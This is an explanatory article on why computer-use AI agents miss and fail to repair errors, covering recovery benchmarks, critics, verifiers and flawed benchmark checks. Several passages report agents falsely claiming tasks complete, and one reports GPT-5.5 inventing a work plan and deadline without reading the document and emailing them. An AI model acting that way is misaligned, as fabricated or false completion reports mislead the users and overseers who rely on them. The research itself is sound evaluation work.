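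The shares probably describe weak agents better than strong ones, because 83% of the test cases that the researchers built from these failures came from three open models, EvoCUA-32B, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and OpenCUA-72B. The rest came from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

### From the mistake to the first visible sign

In one failed run, the user asks for his usual order from the restaurant chain Sweetgreen. The agent, Kimi-K3, needs his order history to find out what that is, but fails to open it at step 3. It doesn't notice and bases its later steps on the mistake. The error becomes visible in the record only at step 43, when the agent wrongly reports that the task is complete.

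Step 3 is the root-cause step, the earliest uncorrected action that led to the failure. The task was still solvable before it. A mistake that the agent undoes two steps later doesn't count as a root cause, however bad it was. The delay before the error becomes visible is the difference between the two step numbers:

delay = (step at which the error becomes visible) − (root-cause step) = 43 − 3 = 40

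When researchers hand a failed run to an agent, they use a separate count called error depth, which is the number of steps taken after the root-cause step before the tested agent takes over. An agent that takes over the Sweetgreen run at a depth of 25 inherits every step through step 28, 15 steps before the error becomes visible.

The median delay before an error became visible was 17 steps, and 78.1% of the errors took at least three. In 602 of the 619 failures, the error became visible before the recording ended, but in 361 of those it did so only at the last step. In those 361 runs, the delay is the number of steps the agent took after the error, so the median partly reflects how long the agents kept working.

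Kimi-K3 could have gone back to the order history at any point, so a long delay doesn't mean that the evidence was unavailable. The delay measures how long an error can stay hidden from an agent that doesn't look for it.

Other errors last just as long even when the evidence is on the screen. EvoCUA-32B once tried to type a command that never reached the terminal. The terminal showed an empty prompt, but the agent assumed the command was still running and waited 96 times, until it ran out of steps. Unlike Kimi-K3, which needed to check an earlier step, EvoCUA-32B needed to question its explanation of the current screen.

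Errors stay hidden in the same way when agents work without a graphical interface. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, command-line work and data analysis. In 84.1% of the failed software and command-line runs, the last step looked correct on its own.

They also found that in command-line tasks, an agent made errors on 5.3% of the steps that followed a correct step and 58.1% of the steps that followed a wrong one.

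### Handing a failed run to an agent

To measure recovery, researchers need to put agents in the middle of a task that has already gone wrong. Bu and colleagues built 1,216 such cases, called GUI-RobustEval, from failed OSWorld runs. CUA-Recovery-Test contains 2,250 cases that Hu and colleagues built from their 619 failures.

Both groups start by locating the root-cause step. People then correct any unrelated mistakes before it, so the run contains only one mistake. Software restores the computer's starting state and repeats the recorded actions up to the chosen depth, which recreates the files and databases as well as the screen. The tested agent then takes over without being told that anything is wrong. It receives the instruction and the recorded history, which is converted into its own format as if it had done the work itself.

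Finding the root cause of a failure is hard when a task takes a hundred steps. Hu and colleagues made it easier by building long tasks from shorter ones, with the result of one used in the next. A program first completes each long task correctly and records every intermediate value. If a failed run then shows a count of nine trophies instead of ten, the researchers can trace the wrong count back to the step that produced it.

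| | GUI-RobustEval | CUA-Recovery-Test |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | OSWorld | long tasks made from a median of three shorter ones |
| Whose failures the agent inherits | those of a fixed group of 12 agents | its own |
| Error depths | 0, 1, 3 and 5 | 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 |
| Step limit | 50, including the replayed steps | 100 after the takeover |
| Text used to judge awareness | first thought after the takeover | first three thoughts after the takeover |

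Both benchmarks report an error awareness rate, the share of cases in which the agent says that something in the earlier work is wrong. A language model judges this by reading the agent's thoughts. In CUA-Recovery-Test, the agent doesn't have to name the exact error, but a general remark about being careful isn't enough.

### Recovery on short tasks

The table shows existing agents' awareness rates and how often they completed the GUI-RobustEval tasks. In "Jedi-7B with GPT-5.1", GPT-5.1 plans and Jedi-7B, a small specialised model, finds the right place on the screen.

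| Agent | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 | Awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 55.1% | 46.1% | 36.9% | 33.5% | 65.4% |
| Jedi-7B with GPT-5.1 | 55.8% | 44.2% | 32.2% | 29.1% | 34.6% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 45.5% | 37.2% | 28.6% | 25.9% | 50.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 39.6% | 34.2% | 27.8% | 23.3% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 16.5% | 13.1% | 11.2% | 33.9% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 28.7% | 15.6% | 8.1% | 10.4% | 5.9% |

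Every agent in the table did much worse at depth 5 than at depth 0, but it's unclear whether depth 0 includes the mistake. Bu and colleagues write, when explaining how they built the benchmark, that the software replays the root-cause step and then the next d steps, so depth 0 would include the mistake. But when they describe the experiments, they write that depth 0 is the "verified-correct prefix only", which would leave it out. The appendix repeats the second description without resolving the difference.

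If depth 0 is free of errors, it shows how well each agent does on these tasks before anything goes wrong. Qwen3-VL-Plus's fall from 55.1% to 46.1% would then be the combined effect of inheriting a mistake and taking one further step. If depth 0 already includes the mistake, the fall is the effect of the further step alone. For every agent tested, the steepest drop per step comes between depths 0 and 1. This is what we would expect if depth 0 were error-free, but a decline that gradually levels off would produce the same pattern.

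The drops from depth 1 to depth 5 don't depend on the answer to this question. The step limit may cause part of them, since replayed steps count towards the 50 and a takeover at depth 5 leaves the agent four fewer steps than one at depth 1. A difference of four steps can hardly explain the full drops, though.

The kind of mistake also made a large difference. On average, agents completed 45.4% of the cases that began with a typing error and 43.1% of those that began with a click on the wrong button. They completed only 12.7% after working on the wrong file, column or slide, and 11.1% after failing to stop when the task was done. The last figure is rough because only 13 failed runs were labeled with that mistake. A wrong column is harder to notice because it looks much like the right one, whereas a wrong button usually opens the wrong menu, which the agent can see at once.

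Qwen3-VL-Plus has the highest awareness rate in the table, but it was also the model used to judge awareness, and the researchers work for Alibaba Cloud, which develops it. They compared its judgments with human ones on 200 samples from three agents, including Qwen3-VL-Plus, and found at least 96% agreement for each agent, so bias in its favour is unlikely to explain the result.

### Recovery in long workflows

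The results in CUA-Recovery-Test are considerably worse. Each cell gives the awareness rate first and then Pass@3 (at least one success in three runs).

| Agent | Depth 0 | Depth 5 | Depth 10 | Depth 15 | Depth 20 | Depth 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20.1 / 20.1 | 26.7 / 24.3 | 32.3 / 20.9 | 28.6 / 20.1 | 16.2 / 25.5 | 21.0 / 18.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.9 / 0.0 | 44.0 / 0.0 | 39.1 / 4.5 | 22.7 / 5.3 | 18.8 / 7.7 | 27.3 / 0.0 |
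| Kimi-K3 | 13.9 / 11.6 | 7.8 / 8.6 | 10.0 / 7.4 | 11.1 / 11.8 | 18.5 / 23.1 | 15.0 / 9.1 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 24.7 / 6.4 | 28.3 / 6.1 | 30.3 / 4.4 | 30.4 / 3.7 | 32.7 / 4.6 | 21.8 / 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25.8 / 1.2 | 21.4 / 0.0 | 23.9 / 0.0 | 18.5 / 0.0 | 14.3 / 0.0 | 15.6 / 0.0 |
| OpenCUA-72B | 26.1 / 0.9 | 20.4 / 0.0 | 22.4 / 0.0 | 14.1 / 0.0 | 19.0 / 0.0 | 19.4 / 0.0 |

No agent noticed more than 44.0% of its errors at any depth, and none completed more than 25.5% of the tasks. GPT-5.5 earned between 54.9% and 68.5% of the partial credit, so it often completed much of a task but left something wrong.

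Hu and colleagues built these workflows by joining shorter tasks. From a clean start, GPT-5.5 completes 85.0% of those shorter tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 completes 68.9% and Kimi-K3 completes 66.9%. The whole difference cannot be attributed to the inherited error, because the workflows are longer and each agent gets only those it has already failed once. Failures cluster by task, so a second attempt from the beginning would probably also go badly. The missing comparison is a run in which the agent takes over just before the mistake, which depth 0 in GUI-RobustEval may provide.

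The scoring also makes the agents look somewhat worse than they are. People and the judging model both assessed 80 tasks attempted by two of the open models. People passed 20 of them, and the judging model passed 15 of those 20 and none of the others. If it is equally strict with the other agents, their true completion rates could be about a third higher, which would still be low. Neither benchmark's results include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so the figures describe an earlier generation of agents.

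### Noticing an error without repairing it

In CUA-Recovery-Test, runs in which the agent noticed the error passed only slightly more often than other runs (15.6% against 12.2%, averaged over the six agents). Noticing the error may not explain even this small difference, since errors that are easy to notice may also be easy to repair.

According to Hu and colleagues, agents often noted a problem but left the affected data unchanged or repaired only some of the consequences. For example, an agent that realises it has ordered nine trophies instead of ten has to find out where the nine came from, correct the order, and check whether the same number also went into an email or a budget. The run still fails if the agent corrects the order but leaves the wrong number in an email.

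Some actions can't be undone. In one run, GPT-5.5 had to summarise a project document and email the summary to a colleague for approval. It invented a work plan and a deadline without opening the document, then sent them. The most an agent can do after that is send a correction. Hu and colleagues don't describe checking that every test case can still succeed, so some of the failures may come from errors that no agent could have repaired.

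Weak grounding can also stop an agent from repairing a mistake. In GUI-RobustEval, GPT-5.1 had nearly the same awareness rate alone (33.9%) as when Jedi-7B found the positions on the screen for it (34.6%). At depth 5, however, it completed 11.2% of the tasks alone and 29.1% with Jedi-7B. In this case, much of the apparent inability to recover came from clicking in the wrong place.

Rahman and colleagues found an even sharper contrast between noticing mistakes and repairing them. Software-engineering agents failed to notice their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of the tasks. Agents in command-line tasks usually noticed theirs but solved only 19%. The researchers attribute the difference to feedback. An agent can see from a failing software test that something is wrong, and from a passing test that its repair worked. Office work on a desktop rarely includes a comparable test,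 such as one that checks whether a spreadsheet has the right year in it.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar gap in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In a third of them, an agent detected the error, but the response never removed the faulty data. Since all 95 runs were failures, successful repairs had little chance of appearing in the sample. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents in its tests rarely tried to return to an earlier state without being told to.

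### Why awareness can rise while completion falls

Between depths 20 and 25, GPT-5.5's rate of noticing errors rose from 16.2% to 21.0%, but its task completion rate fell from 25.5% to 18.9%. Claude Opus 4.8's rate of noticing errors rose from 18.8% to 27.3%, while its completion rate fell from 7.7% to zero.

Hu and colleagues explain this by the agents' history, which holds only the 20 most recent screenshots. As the run continues, the error affects more of what is on the screen, giving the agent more chances to notice that something is wrong. But by depth 25, the screenshot of the original mistake has dropped out of the history. The agent may see a suspicious quantity in an order confirmation but no longer have the page on which it miscounted. It can reopen the document, but it first has to work out that the mistake began there, and by then there is more to repair.

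The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. GPT-5.5 took over only 69 states across all six depths, or fewer than 12 per depth on average, so a single state typically changes the completion rate at a given depth by more than eight percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 took over about twice as many states (139), but its 7.7% could be one completed task out of 13, so its fall to zero could be the loss of a single success.

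EvoCUA-32B took over in 613 states, which makes its results steadier. Its awareness rose from 24.7% at depth 0 to 32.7% at depth 20, while Pass@3 fell from 6.4% to 4.6%. But the failures also change with depth. The researchers leave out any takeover that would come after the error has become visible, so an error that surfaces after eight steps can't provide a test case at depth 25. The number of cases falls from 602 at depth 0 to 231 at depth 25, and those that remain are errors that stayed hidden for at least 25 steps. Using the same failures at every depth, and giving some agents a longer history, would show whether the missing screenshot is the cause.

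### Why good agents overlook their own errors

An agent's success rate from a clean start is a poor predictor of how often it notices its errors. Kimi-K3 completed 66.9% of the shorter tasks from a clean start but noticed only 7.8% to 18.5% of its errors, depending on the depth. OpenCUA-72B completed 5.1% of them and noticed 14.1% to 26.1% of its errors.

But each agent was looking at its own failures, and these differ. OpenCUA-72B fails at nearly everything, so its failures presumably include many obvious blunders, while a strong agent's few failures come from mistakes it didn't catch. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes the same idea for older text models. In its experiments, weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one, perhaps because the stronger model's remaining errors were deeper.

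This can't be the whole explanation, because some of the errors Kimi-K3 missed were detectable. At depth 0, Kimi-K3 detected 13.9% of its own errors, while a small model that Hu and colleagues had trained on recoveries detected 25.0% of them.

The agents' instructions also differed. The prompts for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 included an instruction to check the result after each step, and the prompt for Kimi-K3 did not. OpenCUA's developers trained it on demonstrations with a written reflection at every step, which may make it quicker to express doubt.

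The figures therefore don't show that OpenCUA-72B is better than Kimi-K3 at spotting a given error. In GUI-RobustEval, which doesn't test each agent only on its own failures, awareness and recovery do tend to rise together. The agents in the two benchmarks differ too much for a direct comparison.

### Errors that agents repair on their own

Both benchmarks leave out errors that agents correct themselves, because a root-cause step is by definition one the agent never corrected. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) found 1,403 errors in 1,259 ordinary runs, including successful ones. The agents repaired 725 of these errors (52%), often within a few steps.

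In one of these runs, an agent looking for a flight on Delta's website typed the airport code into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It recognised the problem on the next step and had reopened the site three steps later. CUA-Recovery-Test would not include an error like this.

On OSWorld, agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 repaired 55% of their errors. An agent using GPT-5 on live websites repaired 33%, but its records contained no screenshots, so the annotators may have missed some repairs.

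In 172 of the 725 repairs, the agent fixed the error without showing, in words or behaviour, that it had recognised it. For example, an agent might switch back and forth between two product pages, learn nothing new, and then choose the right product. Judging awareness from what an agent says would miss many such cases. The judges also read only the first one or three thoughts after the takeover, so they would miss an agent that notices the error on its tenth step. This may be why GPT-5.5 completed 25.5% of the tasks at depth 20 while noticing only 16.2% of the errors, though the three attempts allowed by Pass@3 may also contribute to the gap.

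The way the tests present the history may also lower awareness. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) gave language models arithmetic and logic problems containing a wrong claim. The claim appeared either in the model's own reasoning or, word for word, in a message from outside. Claude Sonnet 4 explicitly rejected the claim in 53% of the arithmetic problems when it appeared as the model's own thought, and in 93% when it appeared as a stored memory. Models often reached the right answer without mentioning the wrong claim. These were text problems, with only 30 cases per setting, but agents in both benchmarks also receive the faulty work as their own, so they might object to it more often if it came from somebody else.

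*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports that a model's internal activity can contain information about an error that affects neither its answers nor its later behaviour. A low awareness rate can therefore reflect both agents that fixed the error without mentioning it and agents that had information about the error but never used it.

The 52% repair rate also seems to conflict with Rahman and colleagues' finding that agents failed to recover in 69.5% of runs after their first mistake, because the two studies measure recovery differently. Duan and colleagues count an error as repaired once the agent has resolved that particular problem, while Rahman and colleagues count a recovery only if the agent completes the whole task. For example, an agent that fixes three misplaced clicks and then submits the wrong year's tax return has repaired three of its four errors by the first measure but has not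 recovered by the second.

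## How an agent can tell that a step has failed

Telling an agent to check its work isn't enough. In tests by Hu and colleagues, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had this instruction and still missed more than half of the errors they inherited. Developers can add checks that rely less on the agent's own judgment. Some use a critic, which is a model or program that judges a single step. Others use a verifier, which judges whether the agent completed the whole task.

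| Check, in the order it can run | What goes in | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic before the action | instruction, history, screenshot, proposed action | a click on "Delete" when the task is to rename | results that the screen gives no hint of |
| Waiting for the screen to settle | several screenshots in a row | a page that is still loading | work that continues in the background |
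| Comparing before and after | two screenshots or element lists, and the action | a click that had no effect | changes that don't appear on the screen |
| Checking a predicted result | the prediction and the new screen | a click that opened the wrong menu | a wrong plan whose steps all go as predicted |
| Reading files or databases | the stored data | an edit that the agent never saved | data that the agent can't access |
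| Detecting repetition | recent actions and screens | sixty clicks on a dead button | loops in which the screen keeps changing |
| Verifying the outcome | instruction, record of the run, final state | an unfinished task reported as complete | requirements that the verifier also overlooks |

Developers have combined such checks for some time. The agent in *WorldGUI* (2025) reviewed its plan, checked before each part of the task whether that part was still needed, and checked after each action whether it had worked.

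### Judging an action before it runs

Only a check before the action can stop an agent from deleting a file or sending a payment. *Look Before You Leap* (Wanyan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents GUI-Critic-R1, a critic built for this purpose from the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The critic receives the instruction, the history, the current screenshot and the proposed action. It describes the screen, predicts the most likely result of the action and assesses whether that result helps. It then labels the action right or wrong and, if it is wrong, suggests another. In one example, an agent that had to rename an audio recording was about to press the delete button, and the critic flagged the mistake before the agent did so.

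To train the critic, the researchers took correct actions from public recordings of phone use. To get wrong ones, they had Qwen2.5-VL-7B predict actions for the same screens and kept the predictions that simple rules marked as wrong. They also discarded examples whose labels didn't match GPT-4o's assessment. About 11,000 examples remained, some 6,000 of them with written reasoning. The researchers hid the labels from the models that wrote the reasoning, to keep them from working backwards from the answer. When they replaced the realistic mistakes with randomly substituted actions, the critic's accuracy on new instructions fell from 69.20% to 50.46%, about the same as random guessing.

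After a first round of imitation, the critic writes six answers to each example, and training favours the better ones, as with AgentHijack-Agent. The reward for an answer is

reward = 0.8 × verdict + 0.1 × suggestion + 0.1 × format

where each term is 1 if that part of the answer is right and 0 if it isn't. The small reward for the suggestion matters because the agent needs to know what to do instead.

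| Critic | New instructions | Unfamiliar phone apps | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Critic-R1 | 69.20% | 58.77% | 63.08% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before this training | 54.88% | 57.02% | 59.11% |
| GPT-4o | 66.01% | 62.28% | 68.45% |
| Claude 3.5 | 67.26% | 64.27% | 65.55% |

Training helped a lot on new instructions but added less than two points on unfamiliar phone apps. Every critic in the comparison judged fewer than 70% of the actions correctly.

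On the 116 tasks of the phone benchmark AndroidWorld, adding GUI-Critic-R1 raised the number of tasks an agent completed from 26 (22.4%) to 32 (27.6%), though the gain could partly be luck. GPT-4o made no difference when it judged actions beforehand, but raised the success rate to 25.0% when it judged their results. Wanyan and colleagues explain this by GPT-4o's weak knowledge of what buttons do, which matters more when the critic has to predict a result than when it can see one. As a critic, the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B lowered the rate to 20.3%.

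### Choosing among several actions

An agent can also propose several actions and let a critic choose one. In *Web-Shepherd*, Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025) trained such a critic for use on websites. They argue that judging only finished attempts doesn't suit the web, since an agent can't book eight flights and keep the best one.

Web-Shepherd first turns the instruction into a checklist, usually of three to five subgoals. For each proposed action, it writes a short assessment and then answers "Yes", "In Progress" or "No" for each subgoal. The score uses the probabilities that the model assigns to these answers:

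score = (1/L) × Σ [P(Yes) + 0.5 × P(In Progress)]

Here L is the number of subgoals, and the sum runs over all of them. Suppose the task is to find the cheapest black jacket, and the subgoals are to find jackets, filter by colour, sort by price and open the first result. If the model gives the first subgoal 95% "Yes" and 5% "In Progress", the second 10% "Yes" and 80% "In Progress", and the other two 100% "No", the score is (0.975 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) / 4, or about 0.37. The software scores every proposal and executes the one with the highest score.

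Kim and colleagues trained the model on about 40,000 pairs of actions. Each pair contained a good action that a person recorded and a different one that a language model proposed for the same page. They then tested whether the model could pick the good action out of five at every step of a task. The 8-billion-parameter version did so in 85.0% of WebArena tasks, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did so in at most 15.0%. All the WebArena percentages are multiples of five, so this part of the test may have contained only 20 tasks.

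The live test is more informative. The agent proposed five actions at each step of 165 WebArena tasks, and a critic chose among them.

| Critic that chooses the action | GPT-4o-mini as the agent | GPT-4o as the agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.64% | 31.52% |
| GPT-4o-mini with a checklist | 24.24% | 26.67% |
| Web-Shepherd (8B) | 34.55% | 39.39% |

Web-Shepherd improved both agents, but using GPT-4o-mini as the judge made the stronger agent worse. When GPT-4o-mini judged its own actions without a checklist, its success rate fell to 15.75%. Checklists can also mislead, as when Web-Shepherd listed a filter that the website didn't have. Web-Shepherd sometimes gave scrolling a low score when the next screen would have shown the information the agent needed. Because it only ranks the five proposed actions, it will still choose one when all of them are wrong.

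Later work has focused on where the examples of mistakes come from. *OS-Oracle* (2025) made them by imitating four typical patterns of failure in existing recordings. *GAIA* (2026) argues that artificial errors, such as clicks at random positions, don't resemble those of real agents, and that critics that reason at length slow the agent down. The objection about speed applies to GUI-Critic-R1, but the one about artificial errors applies less, since its wrong actions came from a model's own predictions. *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts its artificial errors into 12 types, including forgetting a necessary earlier step, such as closing a dialog that covers the button.

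More examples won't help if the critic lacks knowledge of the application. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) examines 63 steps on which a critic and human judges disagreed. In 26 of them (41.3%), the critic lacked this knowledge. For example, it mistook the password manager for the place to change cookie settings. An agent with the same gap would have made the same mistake, and this critic would have approved it. In another 14 steps, the critic misread the screen or the effect of an action, and in 12 it overlooked a condition in the instruction.

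### Waiting for the screen to settle

After the action runs, the software has to decide when to take the next screenshot. If it takes one too early, the agent sees the old page and may press "Buy" again. The simplest solution is a fixed pause, which wastes time on fast pages and is too short for slow ones. The software can instead take screenshots until two in a row match, with a time limit like the ones in scripted automation. But a page with a video keeps changing, and a loading page can pause briefly before the rest of it appears.

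A screenshot taken after a fixed delay can leave it unclear what an action did. For *Desktop-Delta Bench*, recording software saved one frame before each action and another about a second after it. Human reviewers discarded 1,182 of the 2,732 pairs (43%) because the two frames didn't point clearly to a single action. Slow screens were only one of the reasons, since different actions can also produce the same picture.

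The screen can also change while the model is deciding what to do. *NaturalGAIA* (2025) reports that phone agents, including one using Claude Sonnet 4.5, sometimes clicked on a screen that had changed in the meantime, for instance because a pop-up had appeared. Waiting after the previous action doesn't prevent this. The software would have to take a new screenshot just before the click and, if the target had moved or was now covered, query the model again.

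### Comparing the screen before and after

If the screen looks the same after a click on "Submit", the click probably failed. Code can check whether the screen changed, without using a model, by comparing the lists of screen elements that many applications provide. Judging whether a change was the right one is harder and usually takes a vision model. For example, the critic in *Mobile-Agent-v3* (2025) receives screenshots from before and after the action, with the click location marked on the first.

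Bu and colleagues built a similar critic, mainly to select training data. It agreed with human experts on about 90% of 200 steps. Another of their critics, which received only the instruction, the history and the screen before the action, agreed on about 89%. These figures don't show how many failed steps the critics caught. If nine out of ten steps are good, a critic that approves every step will agree with the experts 90% of the time.

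*Desktop-Delta Bench* tests part of the ability needed for such a comparison. Its 2,013 test items come from recordings of people doing office tasks on Linux. In 1,550 of them, a model is given the frames before and after an action and must identify the action. In the other 463, it must put three screenshots in order. In 105 of these, one screenshot comes from a different recording and the model must exclude it.

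Gemini 3.6 Flash had the best result for ordering three screenshots from the same recording, at 65.1%. A model that guessed would get 16.7% if it knew that all three belonged together, and 8.3% if it didn't. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised 97.1% of the screenshots from other recordings, but with the same settings it also ordered the remaining two correctly in only 51.4% of cases. An agent that misjudges the order of screens could mistake an old version of a document for the current one.

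Models recognised clicks well, with an F1 score of up to 0.96. F1 combines the share of real clicks that a model finds with the share of its "click" answers that are right. However, a model that always answered "click" would score 0.83, because 71% of the actions were clicks. Keyboard commands were much harder. The best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, named the exact keys in 46.4% of cases.

The 65.1% therefore doesn't measure how many failed steps a model can spot. The benchmark contains no steps that failed to have an effect, because the reviewers kept only pairs with a clear effect. The screenshots to be ordered can also be minutes apart. An agent's task is easier in that it knows which action it just attempted, but harder in that it can't assume the action worked.

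Even a perfect comparison of the screen before and after a step would miss changes that aren't visible. Saving a file, for example, may remove a single character from the title bar or change nothing on the screen. The comparison could also miss an error that produces the expected kind of change, such as opening the tax return for 2023 instead of 2024.

### Checking a result predicted in advance

Comparing the screen before and after an action works better if the agent has first stated what should happen. In *Don't Act Blindly* (2026), Zhang, Xue and colleagues trained an agent to state the expected effect of each action and check for it on the next screen. They observe that agents usually assume their actions worked, so when an action fails because of a delay or an interruption, they repeat it without noticing the failure.

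EvoCUA-32B waited 96 times for a command that had never reached the terminal. If it had predicted beforehand that the command would appear in the terminal window, the first screenshot would have shown that the prediction was wrong. An agent that only checks afterwards whether the screen makes sense can nearly always produce an explanation for what it sees.

An agent's prediction of a step's result has to be specific enough to be wrong if the step fails. When the agent submits an order, it should predict that a confirmation with an order number will appear, because "the page will change" would also be true if an error message appeared. But the same model makes the plan and the prediction, so the prediction shares the plan's mistakes. An agent that counted nine award categories instead of ten could correctly predict that the order form would show nine trophies, and so miss its error.

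### Reading the stored result

Files and databases can show some results that the screen can't. If an agent edits a note, a screenshot shows the new text in the window, but only the file shows whether the text was saved. In *VeriCUA*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a verifier around this distinction between what is on the screen and what the computer has stored. The verifier treats the agent's message that it has finished as a claim, which can suggest where to look but can't confirm anything.

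On AndroidWorld, VeriCUA reached a verdict on more runs when it read files and app databases as well as the screen, and it did not mistake more failed runs for successful ones. All the additional correct verdicts used data from a file or an app's storage.

A check can miss a failure if it looks in the wrong place. On ScienceBoard, a benchmark of scientific software, scripts that a model wrote without first inspecting the program accepted 21.7% of failed runs as successes. Some of these scripts looked for results in the wrong location. VeriCUA, which explores the program before deciding what to check, accepted 5.4%. A check can also alter the work it examines, so VeriCUA can use only a fixed list of read operations, and its software compares the stored data before and after the check.

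On a test machine, the verifier can have access to everything, but an agent that orders a salad for a user can't read the restaurant's database. It has to open the order history or look for a confirmation email. Stored data also won't correct an agent's false belief. If the agent miscounts and orders nine trophies, the order record will match its wrong count.

### Detecting repeated actions

Repetition is the easiest sign of trouble to detect. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 public recordings of runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures, and concluded that the agent had really failed in 122 of them. In 36 of those 122 (29.5%), the main problem was the agent repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page still showed "No Results".

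Dong and colleagues propose a program that looks for repeated actions with an unchanged screen. It would need no model and almost no computation, but they haven't tested it, and they point out that it could mistake a slow page for a failure. A strict comparison would also miss some loops, because a clock in the corner or a drifting pop-up makes every screenshot slightly different. In another 20 runs, the agent was stuck in its planning and had no workable alternative. The screen may well have changed during those loops, in which case the program would miss them. The program would also react only after several wasted steps, so it can't replace checking each action.

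Simple signs of failure could help select which steps to examine with a check that takes more compute. *CUADebug* (2026) instructs its diagnostic model to look first at repeated actions, steps with an execution error, the steps after those errors, and the last step of a failed run.

Dong and colleagues attribute 39.3% of the same 122 failures to verification and feedback, 35.2% to planning and 13.9% to execution and grounding. As with the failures that Hu and colleagues labeled, these shares depend on how actions that had no effect are classified. If those actions count as execution errors, execution rises to 43.4% and verification falls to 9.8%. Both classifications can fit the same run, since the agent may have clicked in the wrong place and then failed to notice. The two language models that labeled the causes agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.41, where 0 is chance agreement and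 1 is complete agreement.

### Verifying the final outcome

When the agent reports that it has finished, a verifier can check the whole task. VeriCUA turns the instruction into a list of requirements, then looks for evidence on each until it has settled the mandatory ones or used up its budget. Confirming a requirement takes one piece of stored evidence, but rejecting one takes two separate checks. If the evidence doesn't settle enough of the requirements, VeriCUA gives no verdict.

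The table shows how often it accepted a failed run, compared with a model that judges the run in one pass and with a script that a model writes for the task. The agent and all the verifiers used Gemini 3 Flash.

| Benchmark | One-pass judge | Generated script | VeriCUA | Runs without a verdict from VeriCUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 15.4% | 16.9% | 7.7% | 18% |
| OSWorld | 27.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% | 22% |
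| ScienceBoard | 24.8% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 30% |

VeriCUA also rejected about 80% of the agent's false reports of completion. Some of its advantage comes from the runs without a verdict, which the researchers count as rejections. Counting them this way makes sense for selecting training data, where losing a good run does little harm, but a user would have to check about one in five OSWorld tasks themselves. VeriCUA confirmed fewer of the successful OSWorld runs than the generated scripts did (71.3% against 78.1%).

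A verifier may detect failures better if it doesn't see the agent's reasoning. The one in *Reflect, Revise, Reuse* (2026) receives the instruction, the screenshots and the actions, but not the agent's reasoning or plans. An agent that failed because of a false belief will usually have written a convincing account based on that belief, and a verifier that reads the account may accept it.

### Command-line work and the two MyPCBench scores

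A verifier that is given only screenshots can't check work done on the command line. Suppose an agent uses a short script to remove duplicate rows from a spreadsheet. The desktop looks the same before and after, so the screenshots don't show whether the rows are gone. The verifier may fail a correct run, or accept an agent's claim of success when the script did nothing. The terminal output and the file itself would show whether the script worked.

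GPT-5.5's official score is 45.1% on MyPCBench, the 184 shorter tasks from which Hu and colleagues built their workflows. It scored 85.0% in their own evaluation, where the judge also read terminal output and tool responses. They conclude that judging by screenshots underestimates agents that tend to use the command line.

The explanation of the problem is convincing, but the two scores measure different things. The first is the share of tasks in which the agent met every criterion, and the second is Pass@3, which allows three attempts. With the same judge, an agent with a 45.1% chance of success on every task would reach 83.5% in three attempts (1 − 0.549³). Real failures cluster by task, so three attempts would probably add less than that, and the better judge may account for the rest of the increase. To measure the judge's effect, someone would have to score the same runs with both judges.

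*MyPCBench* (2026) offers another explanation for the low score: GPT models tend to report completion before taking the last action that the criteria require. Results in *Qwen-CUA* (2026) fit this. On the tasks labeled "CUA-only", GPT-5.5 earned 81.8% of the partial credit but completed only 25.0% perfectly, whereas Claude Opus 4.8 earned 89.4% and completed 65.0% perfectly. If the label means that these tasks require the graphical interface, screenshots should have shown most of the work, so missing terminal output is unlikely to explain the gap.

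### When the verdict itself is wrong

A benchmark's official checks can also be wrong. Dong and colleagues examined 150 failures and found that the verdict was wrong in 23 of them (15.3%). In 16 of these, the check had rejected a successful run, and in the other seven, the task was impossible or broken. For example, one WebArena agent was marked as failing even though it had correctly listed the five books requested, and one OSWorld task was a question about the battery of a virtual machine that had no battery.

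With only 150 runs, the true share could lie between about 10% and 22%. The estimate also depends on who judges, ranging from 7.7% to 20.2% on the 104 recordings that two language models and two groups of people all reviewed. The two models found 14 and 10 wrongly rejected runs when they had screenshots, and 8 and 6 when they didn't.

The audit covered only runs scored as failures, so it can't show how often benchmarks accept bad work. Other audits suggest that this is common. *Veritas* (2026) reports that 27 of 82 official checks in Agents' Last Exam accepted a wrong result or rejected a correct one. One of them compared five totals but not the customer assigned to each transaction, so it gave full marks when every transaction was assigned to "unknown customer". People make such mistakes too. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rejected 8 of 30 web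 runs that human annotators had accepted. In one, the agent was asked to find a product pictured with a desktop screenshot but chose one pictured with a phone screenshot.

### What false alarms cost

A check that rarely misses a failure can still raise mostly false alarms. If 5 of every 100 steps fail, a check that catches 90% of the failures but also flags 10% of the good steps will raise 4.5 real alarms (90% of 5) and 9.5 false ones (10% of 95). Only about a third of its alarms are real.

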